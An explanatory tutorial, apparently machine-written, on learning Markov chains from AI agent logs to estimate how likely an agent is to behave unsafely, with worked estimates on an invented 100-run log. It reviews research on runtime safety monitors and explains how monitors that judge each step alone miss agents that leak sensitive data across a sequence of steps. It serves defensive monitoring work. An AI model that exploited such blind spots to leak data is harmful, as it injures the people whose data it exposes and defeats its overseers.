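# Learning Markov chains from agent logs to estimate the risk of unsafe behaviour

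## Markov chains, agent logs and the question they answer

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is a mathematical model of something that moves between a finite number of states, one step at a time, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Engineers have used such chains for decades to estimate how often a system will fail. Since about 2025, several research groups have fitted them to the logs of AI agents. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, repeatedly picks an action and receives the result until the task is over.

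Developers give agents access to files, email, databases and code, so a run that goes wrong can leak a customer list or wipe a folder. They can estimate this risk by fitting a Markov chain to past runs and computing the probability that a run now in a particular state will eventually enter an unsafe one.

### What a log contains

The log of one run lists the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) writes this as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ), where each action a is typically a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, and each observation o is what the tool returned. Its runs were mostly 2 to 25 steps long. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents the TraceToChain procedure for fitting chains to agent runs, adds a final entry for success or failure. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also records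 the condition of the agent and its surroundings after each action. This suits a household robot or a car, where the resulting condition, such as a stove being on, matters more than the command that caused it.

A log of this kind contains no states in the Markov sense. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task, but nobody writes down the underlying state structure. The study found only 6 to 42 distinct kinds of event in its traces. A coding agent, for example, repeatedly cycles through searching, editing and executing. Counting is worthwhile because the same few events recur from run to run.

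### Why checking single steps can miss the harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the internal database, reads some customer emails, saves the material to a working file and sends the summary through an external email service, but the message includes the raw customer data. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that a monitor judging each action independently would probably approve all of them. They call this safety drift, where safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true at every step t but the run as a whole violates a safety rule.

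Risk can also build up as time passes. In Wang and colleagues' example, a household agent puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a package from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither turning on the stove nor walking to the porch breaks a rule, but the risk grows while the agent is away.

This is an argument against checks that ignore earlier steps. A reviewer who read the whole history before approving the email could notice that an earlier step had accessed customer records. A state label such as "sensitive data read" keeps some of that history with less effort, because it can stay attached to the run until the run ends. But many runs read sensitive data for good reasons and finish without incident, so an operator deciding whether to step in also needs to know how often runs go wrong after reaching that state.

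### An invented log of 100 runs

A small invented log makes the definitions concrete. It contains 100 complete runs of an agent that handles office documents, and each step carries one of four labels:

- W (working): the agent is busy and has not read any sensitive data.
- D (sensitive data read): the agent has read sensitive data at some point in the run, and the task is still open.
- F (finished safely): the run ended without a leak.
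- U (unsafe): the agent has sent sensitive data out.

Every run starts in W. A run that reads W, W, D, D, F contributes one move from W to W, one from W to D, one from D to D and one from D to F. Adding up the moves of all 100 runs gives these counts:

| From | to W | to D | to F | to U | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 400 |
| D | 0 | 120 | 34 | 6 | 160 |

That makes 560 moves, or 5.6 per run on average. Ninety-four runs ended in F and six in U.

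In a diagram of the chain, W is on the left, D is in the middle, and F and U are on the right. W has an arrow back to itself, one to D and one to F. D has an arrow back to itself, one to F and one to U. F and U each have only an arrow back to themselves, because the run is over. D has no arrow to W because, by definition, an agent in D has read something, and it cannot undo that. W has no arrow to U because no run in the log made that move. A single command that read a file and posted it online would make it, though, and we can't tell from the counts alone whether a move is impossible or just rare.

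### The definitions

A *state* is a label, computed from the log, that summarises the agent's situation at one step. The *abstraction* is the rule that computes this label. A *run*, or trace, is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ recorded in one complete execution of the agent.

A *DTMC* consists of a finite set of states S and a function P, where P(s, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s. For every state s, the values P(s, s′) add up to 1, because each step leads either to another state or back to s. The definition in Katoen's lecture notes, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, also includes an initial distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state, and a labelling, which lists the statements true in each state. In the invented log, the probability of starting in W is 1, and the only label that matters is "unsafe",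 which is true in U alone.

The *transition matrix* is P written as a table, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. For the invented log, it has four rows and four columns. The rows for W and D are unknown until someone estimates them from the counts. The row for F has a 1 in column F and zeros elsewhere, and the row for U has a 1 in column U and zeros elsewhere.

Those last two rows show that F and U are *absorbing states*, which the chain never leaves because P(s, s) = 1. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* calls a chain absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and every state has a path to one; the other states are *transient*. Its example is a man on a four-block street who turns left or right with equal probability at each corner until he reaches home or a bar, and then stays there. Similarly, the agent in the invented log moves about in W and D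 for a while before ending in F or U.

Write B for the set of unsafe states, here just {U}, and Xₜ for the state at step t. The *reachability probability* of a state s is the probability that a run from s ever enters an unsafe state:

r(s) = Pr(Xₜ ∈ B for some t ≥ 0 | X₀ = s)

*Bounded reachability* is the same probability within a stated number of steps h:

r(s, h) = Pr(Xₜ ∈ B for some t ≤ h | X₀ = s)

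The bounded value never decreases as h grows, and it never exceeds r(s). Wang and colleagues use 1 − r(s), the probability of remaining safe. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies the bounded definition to success instead of harm, giving the probability that the agent completes its task by step d.

How the chain ends determines which of the two quantities is informative. Dhodapkar and Pishori use five risk levels, and only the worst, "violated", is absorbing. Their chain has no state for a safe finish, so every run in the model reaches a violation if it goes on long enough, and r(s) equals 1 for every state. They therefore rely on the bounded version. The invented log includes a safe finish, so both quantities are informative for it.

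### Two assumptions

Calling a process a DTMC commits the modeller to two claims. The *Markov property* says that the next state depends only on the current one:

Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = s′ | Xₜ = s, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₀) = Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = s′ | Xₜ = s)

*Time-homogeneity* says that this probability is the same number, P(s, s′), at every step t.

In the invented log, the Markov property means that an agent in D is equally likely to leak on its next move whether it read the sensitive file one step ago or ten steps ago, and whatever it did earlier in W. Time-homogeneity means that the chance of moving from W to D is the same at step 3 as at step 30. The table of counts relies on this, because it adds early and late moves in one cell.

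LLM agents do not satisfy the Markov property. The model chooses its actions based on the interaction history, as Wang and colleagues specify in their formal description of an agent, and a label like D discards nearly all of that history. The modeller needs only a weaker condition, which is that the rest of the history should add little to a prediction of the next label once the current label is known. Whether this condition holds depends on the choice of labels. Wang and colleagues list the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results, since a coarse abstraction may leave out delayed effects and so bias the estimated probabilities.

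The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. D does this for the reading of sensitive data. Dhodapkar and Pishori's states record the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far and the most powerful kind of tool it has used. For the stove, Wang and colleagues include a condition that becomes true once the agent has been away longer than the time limit, so the state also contains information about elapsed time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats both assumptions as claims to test against the log, and it describes the fitted chain as a compact summary that need not recover every hidden state of the agent.

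### From log to decision

Getting from a pile of logs to a decision about a running agent takes eight steps:

1. Choose the abstraction and say which states are unsafe.
2. Translate each run into states and count the moves.
3. Turn the counts into a transition matrix.
4. Calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each of the others, ever or within h steps.
5. Work out how far off that probability might be, given how few runs the log contains.
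6. Test whether the runs behave as the two assumptions require.
7. Check whether the logged runs resemble the ones the agent will carry out in use.
8. Set a warning threshold, meaning the predicted probability of a violation at which a monitor acts, and decide what the monitor should do.

The calculation in step 4 assumes the matrix is correct. It returns a precise-looking probability even when the log has only five runs or the labels are badly chosen, so steps 5 to 7 come before any decision.

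### Where the idea comes from

A. A. Markov introduced the basic concepts of Markov chains in 1907. The standard treatment of absorbing chains is *Finite Markov Chains* by Kemeny and Snell (1976, first published in 1960). They showed that two types of chain, absorbing and ergodic, suffice for all types of problems about finite chains, and that simple matrix operations give the quantities of interest for each type. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) applied Markov chains to the reliability of computer programs. His model combined the reliability of each module with measured probabilities of moving from one module to another, which reflected how people used the program. Cheung argued that software with known faults can still serve its users reliably if their requests avoid the faulty parts.

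Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Katoen credits to Hansson and Jonsson (1994), then added a language for stating requirements such as "the probability of reaching U within ten steps is below 0.05", which software can check against a given chain. To build the chain, engineers often relied on expert guesses or figures from similar systems. Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009) observed in *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* that such estimates are seldom correct and may go out of date. Their method updated the model's probabilities from new data while the software ran, so that an operator could detect or predict a broken requirement. They tried it on a simulated web service modelled as a DTMC. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues later argued in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* for continual checks of this sort in critical software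 that adapts itself.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply these methods to agents. ProbGuard and SafetyDrift use the chain to warn of violations during a run, and TraceToChain uses it to measure reliability. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* cites Kemeny and Snell as well as Cheung, and states that it adds no new Markov-chain theory. Other work counts moves only to describe behaviour. For example, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) mapped every tool call in ten simulated worlds to a state to show how the agents spent their time. The mathematics carries over from ordinary software almost unchanged, but anyone who models an agent has to decide what the states are. Cheung could use the modules into which a conventional program is already divided.

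## Turning logs into states and marking the unsafe ones

The easiest way to choose states is to state the harm exactly and then work out which facts would reveal it. In the invented log, the harm is that the agent sends sensitive data out. Labelling a step U requires knowing that a message went to an outsider and contained sensitive data. Predicting the leak also requires knowing whether the agent has read anything sensitive so far, because it can't leak data it hasn't read. These facts produce the labels U and D. An abstraction for this harm can ignore the length of the agent's messages and the number of files it has created.

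Some facts are needed to define harm even though they don't improve prediction. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data exposure, which records how sensitive the agent's reading has been, from SafetyDrift's states, accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They attributed this to redundancy, since agents in their tasks that opened sensitive files nearly always moved on to more powerful tools in the same step or the next. They kept data exposure anyway, because without it the model would treat running code on public data like running code with passwords at hand. Choosing states by predictive accuracy alone would have removed the information needed to tell a leak from an ordinary email.

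Methods for building states differ mostly in how much a person has to specify beforehand.

### Lists of true-or-false conditions

ProbGuard needs the most specification. Wang and colleagues take the conditions directly from the safety rule. For the ten-minute rule about the stove, suitable conditions are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than ten minutes". A state is the list of answers. For example, (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on and the agent has left, but not for long. In general, n conditions φ₁, …, φₙ turn a detailed situation v into

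s(v) = (φ₁(v), φ₂(v), …, φₙ(v)), where each entry is 0 or 1.

The unsafe states are those that break the rule, here (1, 0, 1).

Three conditions give 2³ = 8 possible lists. Two are contradictory, since the agent can't be in the kitchen and also have been away for more than ten minutes, so six remain. ProbGuard drops such combinations. The modeller also rules out impossible moves. For instance, a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination, so a collision is an absorbing state. In the invented log, the modeller would rule out the move from D to W in the same way. The move from W to U would remain possible, so smoothing could give that move a small probability.

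A rule with a deadline needs a timer in the model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a traffic law that requires a car to move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. They add a counter that starts at 100 and drops by one in every control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second. The counter returns to idle if the car moves and enters an absorbing violation state if time runs out. It has 103 possible values, and the law's four conditions have 16 possible combinations, so the combined model can have up to 16 × 103 = 1,648 states. Because the counter follows a fixed rule, the log is needed only to estimate probabilities for the 16 combinations. This greatly reduces the data required, but it assumes that the car is as likely to move off with nine seconds left as with one.

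The abstractions took about 200 lines of Python for household agents and 250 for driving, and an expert had to name the conditions. Anyone can see from the conditions why a state counts as unsafe. However, the chain can't show a kind of harm that nobody thought of, because no condition covers it.

### Running maxima

SafetyDrift's states suit agents that work with files, code and email. Each state has three parts:

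- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials.
- Tool escalation is the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far: reading only, writing files, executing code or using the network.
- Reversibility records whether its actions can be undone fully, partially or not at all.

The first two are running maxima, so they never fall. D in the invented log works the same way but has only two values.

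There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order until one matches, assign each combination to one of five risk levels. Working through all 60 gives this distribution:

| Risk level | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27 | Internal data, reading only |
| Mild | 14 | Sensitive data, reading only |
| Elevated | 10 | Credentials, reading only |
| Critical | 7 | Credentials, code executed |
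| Violated | 2 | Sensitive data, network used, irreversible |

Running maxima lose the order of events. Suppose an agent fetches a public web page, then reads a sensitive file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. Its maxima are now "sensitive" and "network", and its latest action is irreversible. Under the published rules this state is a violation, although the agent has sent no sensitive data anywhere. To avoid this, the state would have to record whether the agent used the network after reading the sensitive file.

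### Clusters of similar steps

TraceToChain requires less from the modeller. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the procedure first turns each step into a list of numbers. These can encode simple facts, such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step was a retry, or a language model can produce them from the agent's written reasoning. Ward clustering then groups the steps, starting with each step in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. The procedure chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. Each group becomes a state, with a name such as "plan" or "tool result".

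Clustering groups similar steps, but their similarity may have little to do with how dangerous they are. If the features record only the tool and the error code, sending a harmless summary looks much the same as sending a customer list. The procedure also encodes each step separately, so the encoding omits that the agent read something sensitive ten steps earlier unless the modeller adds this as a feature.

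Anyone using TraceToChain to estimate risk would also have to relabel the end states by harm, because its success and failure states refer to whether the agent completed the task. An agent that gives up on a refund has failed without causing harm, while one that sends a report with the customer list attached may count as a success.

### Automata inferred from whole runs

An automaton, in this context, is a set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. Methods that infer one from runs let the data decide which histories belong to the same state. ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, is the classic example. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, adapted it to systems that respond to inputs, and the core of their procedure is the same:

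1. Arrange the runs in a tree, with one node for each distinct opening sequence. In the invented log, the sequences W, D and W, W, D lead to different nodes, although both end in D.
2. Compare two nodes with the same label. They are compatible if similar things happen next, and if the same is true of the nodes that follow them.
3. Merge compatible nodes, add up their counts and repeat.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities.

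This can preserve relevant history automatically, because two nodes labelled D stay apart if their futures differ enough. The usual test for "enough" treats two nodes as similar when

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

Here n₁ and n₂ count how often runs moved on from each node, f₁ and f₂ count how often a particular label came next, and ε is a setting. As Mao and colleagues put it, two nodes are compatible if there is no evidence against it, and there rarely is any when data are scarce. Suppose two histories have 20 runs each, and the agent leaks next in three runs after the first history and in none after the second. With ε = 0.005, the difference of 0.15 is far below the threshold of 0.77, so the algorithm merges a risky history with a safe one. At these rates, it would need about 530 runs through each node to keep them separate.

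ALERGIA also needs short labels that recur, but raw logs are full of commands and free text. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the runs of an agent that tested the security of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. They recorded 20 runs on each machine, with at most 20 turns per run. The language model proposed categories for the actions and results in the runs, merged categories with the same meaning, and assigned each step a pair of categories. The final step of each run was also labelled "success" or "fail". ALERGIA then learned a chain from the labelled runs. Two of the resulting chains had 41 and 57 states. Since 20 runs of 20 turns make at most 400 steps, a chain with 57 states has at most about seven observed transitions out of each state on average. That may be enough to show an engineer how the agent tends to proceed, which was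 the purpose, but it is very little data for estimating the probability of a rare harm.

*Automata from Agent Traces*, from August 2026, skips the statistical test and merges all nodes that end in the same event. Each state therefore represents the last event, and the number of states is the number of kinds of event plus one. The researchers tried this on twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs, covering coding, web browsing, desktop use, customer service and safety tests. The automata had 7 to 43 states and could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in runs not used to build them. ALERGIA did about as well but used up to six times as many states. RPNI, an older method that needs examples of impossible runs to work properly, produced 59,510 states on one set of coding runs.

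The study then tested whether the automata help to predict which runs fail. A classifier received features for each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred there, along with measures of how surprising the sequence of events was. The results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

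| Dataset | Runs | States | States with ALERGIA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 0.941 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safety) | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 0.894 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 0.799 |
| OSWorld (desktop use) | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | 0.774 |

Only ATBench labels runs as safe or unsafe. The others record whether the agent completed the task, so most of this evidence is about task failure and reveals little about harm.

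The study also rebuilt ProbGuard for five of the datasets. These had no handwritten safety conditions, so the researchers used the latest event as the state and treated events common in failed runs as unsafe. Even with the best of 20 configurations for each dataset, the rebuilt version averaged 0.641, against 0.817 for the automaton's features. *Automata from Agent Traces* attributes the gap partly to ProbGuard's states having too few visits each. This is doubtful because the automaton also has one state per kind of event. A likelier cause is that the classifier had access to message lengths and error rates. On the SWE-agent runs, transition probabilities alone scored only 0.626, while the full set of features scored 0.813. The rebuilt version does show how much ProbGuard depends on its handwritten conditions.

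The method removes one-off digressions by deleting any transition seen exactly once, unless it is the only way out of a state. This would be dangerous in a risk estimate. If a single run in the invented log had gone straight from W to U, for example, the method would have deleted that transition. Anyone using the method for safety work should exempt transitions into unsafe states.

### Coarse states and fine states

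A coarse state can hide large differences in risk. Suppose that 10 of the 40 runs that entered D had read passwords and the other 30 had read customer records, and that five of the six leaks involved passwords. The leak rate would be 50% for passwords and about 3% for customer records, but the estimate for D would be the overall rate of 15%. Splitting D in two would show the difference, though the estimate for customer records would then be based on a single leak.

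When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their tasks in SafetyDrift, a run at the mild level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while a run at the critical level had only a 29.5% chance. The mild level appeared riskier because mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states came from tasks of all kinds. The researchers fitted a separate chain for each of their four task categories, which amounts to adding the category to the state. In research and communication, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% from mild and 96.9% from elevated. In system administration and code debugging, it was below 5% from every state.

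But splitting a state spreads the same moves over more rows of the matrix. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted their chain to the five risk levels because they had only 2,375 moves for fitting. The 60 combinations would have averaged about 40 outgoing moves each, with far fewer for unusual combinations.

*Automata from Agent Traces* reports worse predictions with both too little and too much detail. Labelling each event only by who produced it (the user, the agent or a tool) left four datasets with at most three kinds of event, and the AUROC for failure was 0.05 to 0.20 lower than with more detailed labels. In repeated tests on the training data, with the same features and classifier, ALERGIA's larger automata predicted failure worse than the compact automata on eight of nine datasets and equally well on the ninth. RPNI produced thousands of states, which were visited so rarely that they predicted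 the next event worse than a method that ignored the state.

Ideally, software would find the right level of detail for the states automatically. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard approach in software verification, starts with coarse states, looks for a predicted violation that the real system could not produce, and splits the states responsible. TriCEGAR, a 2026 system by Koohestani and colleagues, builds states automatically from agent logs. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, it builds them using conditions from decision trees, and its model also represents the agent's choice of action. ATLAS automates the labelling but does not revise the categories once the chain is built. Automatic splitting is also limited by the same shortage of data as splitting by hand. If only six runs ended in a leak, the software has six examples from which to learn which differences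 matter.

### Why the chain needs a safe ending

A run that ends without harm needs its own absorbing state. If we delete that state, F, from the invented log, the 60 moves from W to F and the 34 from D to F disappear, leaving 340 moves from W and 126 from D. Of those 126, 120 return to D and 6 go to U. An agent in D therefore stays there with probability 120/126 at each step. The probability that it is still in D after n steps is (120/126)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so it reaches U with probability 1. An agent in W eventually moves to D, so the chain predicts that every run will end in U, even though 94 runs in the log ended safely.

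Dhodapkar and Pishori report this result for SafetyDrift, writing that "every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised". It arises because their chain has no safe end state. Without one, the probability of eventual violation is 1 however rare violations are, as long as every level has some route to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the result to monotonicity, the property that data exposure and tool escalation never fall, but an agent could finish its work at the mild level without either of them falling.

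Of the 357 runs, 186 ended in a violation and 171 did not. The runs without a violation include 86 of the 90 system administration runs and 65 of the 67 code debugging runs. The model had no end state for runs without a violation, so the transition matrix did not record that they had stopped.

The researchers note that the claim applies only to agents that operate indefinitely. They add that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and that the useful figure is the probability of unsafe behaviour within the expected length of a task. A version of the argument is also sound for an agent that receives one task after another. If each run independently has a 6% chance of a leak, as in the invented log, the chance of at least one leak in 50 runs is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. That calculation needs the safe ending, because the 6% comes from counting the runs that reached it.

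Limiting the number of steps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the invented log, an agent in D has an 11.4% chance of leaking within five steps with F and a 21.6% chance without it. The second figure is already higher than the 15% of runs from D that ever leaked, because without F the chain keeps the agent exposed to risk after its work is done. SafetyDrift's five-step probabilities have the same problem wherever runs tend to finish within five steps.

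F should contain only runs that finished. A run that hit a time limit is censored, and counting it as safe would make the agent look safer than it is.

### When the label is wrong

Everything so far assumes that U correctly marks unsafe behaviour. In SafetyDrift, fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity labelled 85% of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori reviewed a sample and found the rule-based labels mechanically correct. However, the rules label an email by whether the agent read sensitive data before sending it, not by what the email contains. An agent that removed every customer's name before sending a summary therefore receives the same label as one that attached the whole database. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

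This matters for their most striking result, that all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation. These tasks included client correspondence and meeting summaries, which almost always require an agent to read internal material and send something. A label triggered by that combination may partly reflect the agent doing what it was asked. The 85.1% and 96.9% figures depend on the same labels. Commands have a similar problem because the rules assign every command the same risk, whatever it does.

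Mistaking an unsafe step for a safe one is harder to notice than the reverse error. An agent might paste a confidential figure into a public document, and a classifier given only "file written" would label the step safe.

Unsafe runs are usually rare, so a few wrong labels can change the estimate a lot. If three of the six leaks in the invented log were actually properly cleaned summaries, the share of runs that leaked would fall from 6% to 3%. If instead three of the 34 runs that went from D to F had leaked unnoticed, the share would rise to 9%. Labelling a larger log by the same rules would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the error from wrong labels.

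Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a classifier that reads the content of each action, which would take more computation. For a log of this size, a person could read the six runs that ended in U and the 34 that passed through D and ended in F. The other 60 are worth at least a spot check, because the classifier that assigned the states may have missed a sensitive file the agent opened and so kept the run out of D.

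## Estimating transition probabilities from counts

Once every step has a label, the log comes down to a table of counts, and the obvious way to fill a row of the transition matrix is to divide each count by the row's total. Runs in the invented log made 160 moves from D, and 6 of them went to U, so the estimate of P(D, U) is 6/160, or 0.0375. In general, if nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j and nᵢ is the number of departures from i, the *frequency estimate* is

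p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ.

As in the table of counts, a move from a state back to itself counts as a departure. The two unknown rows of the matrix become:

| From | to W | to D | to F | to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

### Why dividing the counts gives the best fit

The frequency estimate is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, meaning the set of probabilities under which the log would have been most likely to occur. A chain assigns each run the product of the probabilities of its moves. Across the whole log, each probability therefore appears as a factor as many times as the move occurred. The factors for D are

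L = p_DD¹²⁰ · p_DF³⁴ · p_DU⁶, where p_DD + p_DF + p_DU = 1.

The factors for W involve different probabilities, so we can maximise each row by itself. Taking logarithms turns the product for D into 120 ln p_DD + 34 ln p_DF + 6 ln p_DU. Adding a tiny amount to p_DF raises this sum at a rate of 34/p_DF, and taking the same amount away from p_DU lowers it at a rate of 6/p_DU. At the maximum no such exchange can help, so the rates must be equal:

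120/p_DD = 34/p_DF = 6/p_DU.

Each probability is therefore its count divided by the same number. The three probabilities add up to 1, so that number is the total count, 160. The same argument works for a row of any length.

Other rows may fit almost as well. For example, the log is 72% as likely under a row of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 as under the best-fitting row. Six leaks are too few to tell a leak probability of 0.05 from one of 0.0375.

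### Moves that never appear in the log

A transition with a count of zero gets an estimated probability of zero, as if it were impossible. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so every path that uses this transition also gets a probability of zero. If all routes to U use it, the estimated probability of reaching U is exactly 0.

Suppose the developers had recorded only ten runs, and all ten had finished safely:

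| From | to W | to D | to F | to U | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The frequency estimate of P(D, U) is now 0/16, so the fitted agent can never leak. But the agent in the larger log, which leaks in 6% of its runs, would complete ten runs without a leak with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

*On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) describes the same failure using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The divergence is infinite whenever the estimate gives probability zero to an outcome that can happen. If such an outcome is so rare that the sample will probably miss it, the frequency estimate will probably have infinite divergence.

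SafetyDrift's matrix contains zeros of this kind. None of its 2,375 moves went directly from "safe" to "violated", and Dhodapkar and Pishori print a dash in that cell. Their rules allow the move, since one irreversible command could read a sensitive file and send it over the network. They print the same dash for the move from "critical" to "safe", which the running maxima make impossible. They mention no smoothing, so a reader can't tell from the matrix whether a dash marks a move the definitions rule out or one the agents happened not to make.

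### Adding a constant to the counts

Additive smoothing pretends that every possible move occurred a little more often than it did. It adds a constant α to each count and enlarges the total to match:

p̂ᵢⱼ = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα),

where kᵢ is the number of possible next states from i. With α = 1 the method is usually called Laplace smoothing. The estimates still add up to 1, and the effect of the constant fades as the counts grow.

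In ProbGuard, Wang and colleagues apply the formula only to transitions that their rules permit. They set α to 1, let kᵢ be the number of permitted transitions from state i, and keep the probability of all other transitions at zero. In the ten-run log, the permitted moves from D go to D, F and U, and their probabilities become 13/19, 5/19 and 1/19. The leak probability per move rises from 0 to 5.3%, while P(D, W) remains 0. In the 100-run log, the same α raises the leak probability only from 3.75% to 4.3%.

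The constant noticeably affects the estimates when there are only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, as in ProbGuard. If each run leaves a state once and the state has three permitted successors, an unsafe move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also uses α = 1, but TraceToChain adds it to every cell of a row, including both end states. This requires no knowledge of which moves are possible, but it gives some probability to moves that the labels forbid, and the total added to each row grows with the number of states. One of the paper's example chains represents ReAct, a design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The published probability of failing directly from the "wait" state is 0.057. That matches 2/35, the result of observing one failure in 27 departures and adding 1 to the numerator and 8 to the denominator.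 The frequency estimate would be 0.037, so smoothing raised the figure by about half. The effect would be far greater in the 57-state chain that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned, where each state had about seven observed departures on average. Adding 1 to each of 57 cells would make the added counts outnumber the observed ones by about eight to one.

For driving, Wang and colleagues went back to plain frequencies. Their cars stayed in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and the probabilities of moving between states were below 1 in 100,000. With smoothing, their error guarantee would have needed an impractical number of runs. Smoothing would also distort these small probabilities, since adding one count to 1,000 departures makes an unseen move about a hundred times too likely. Plain frequencies avoid this, but they treat every unseen move as impossible.

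### The constant as a prior belief

Smoothing looks like a fudge, but it follows from Bayesian statistics if we accept a particular starting belief. A *Dirichlet distribution* describes how plausible each possible row of probabilities is before any data arrive. In its symmetric form, a row (p₁, …, pₖ) has a density proportional to

p₁^(α−1) · p₂^(α−1) · … · pₖ^(α−1).

Multiplying this prior by the likelihood, p₁^n₁ · … · pₖ^nₖ, adds each count to the matching exponent. The result, the *posterior*, is another Dirichlet distribution. Its mean for move j is (nⱼ + α)/(n + kα), where n is the total count. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* points out that this mean is the smoothed estimate. The spread of the posterior also gives credible intervals, which are ranges of plausible values for each probability.

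*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes a sense in which the estimate is optimal. If the true rows come from the assumed Dirichlet distribution, no other predictor has a lower expected cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what happens next. This result supports using the estimate for safety only if that assumption holds.

With α = 1, all rows are equally plausible before any data are counted, and the average row for D gives a probability of one third to each of D, F and U. Few developers would expect an agent that has read sensitive data to leak it on a third of its moves. This prior belief has the weight of three imaginary departures from D, one of them a leak, so it has little effect on an estimate from 160 real departures but a considerable effect on one from 16. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces that weight to 0.3 of a departure, but the belief is no more reasonable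 because the average row stays the same.

The constants can differ. If experience with an earlier version of the agent suggests that about one in 20 runs through D ends in a leak, the developers could add 0.95 to the count for F and 0.05 to the count for U. Others can then see this assumption and dispute it.

### What ten runs can say about the risk

These are the probabilities that a run starting in W ever reaches U, under four sets of assumptions:

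| Assumptions | Ten-run log | 100-run log |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0% | 6.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| α = 1 | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| α = 1, and W→U is also possible | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The choice of assumptions changes the estimate by less than two percentage points with 100 runs, but with ten runs it changes the estimate from zero to one run in seven, even though the counts are the same in every row of the table. With so few runs, the estimate depends mostly on the assumptions, and the log adds little beyond the share of runs that pass through D. Combining the developers' belief about the earlier version with α = 1 everywhere else would give 0.4%.

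The 6.9% estimate is close to the 6% in the larger log only by luck. An agent that leaked once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly also produce a ten-run log with no leaks, and if the other counts were the same, the estimate would still be 6.9%.

The last row of the table shows the effect of changing the *support*, the set of possible moves. Allowing W→U adds one imaginary leak to the counts for W, a state that every run passes through, and this doubles the ten-run estimate. Sometimes the support alone determines the result, as it did for SafetyDrift's prediction that every run eventually ends in a violation.

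### Estimating how much the log has missed

Additive smoothing assumes an amount of probability for unseen moves. Good–Turing estimation tries to infer that amount from the data. The method goes back to Good and Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, according to Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything absent from the sample, as

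(number of kinds of event seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If we removed one observation at random, it would be new to the remaining sample only if its kind had occurred exactly once.

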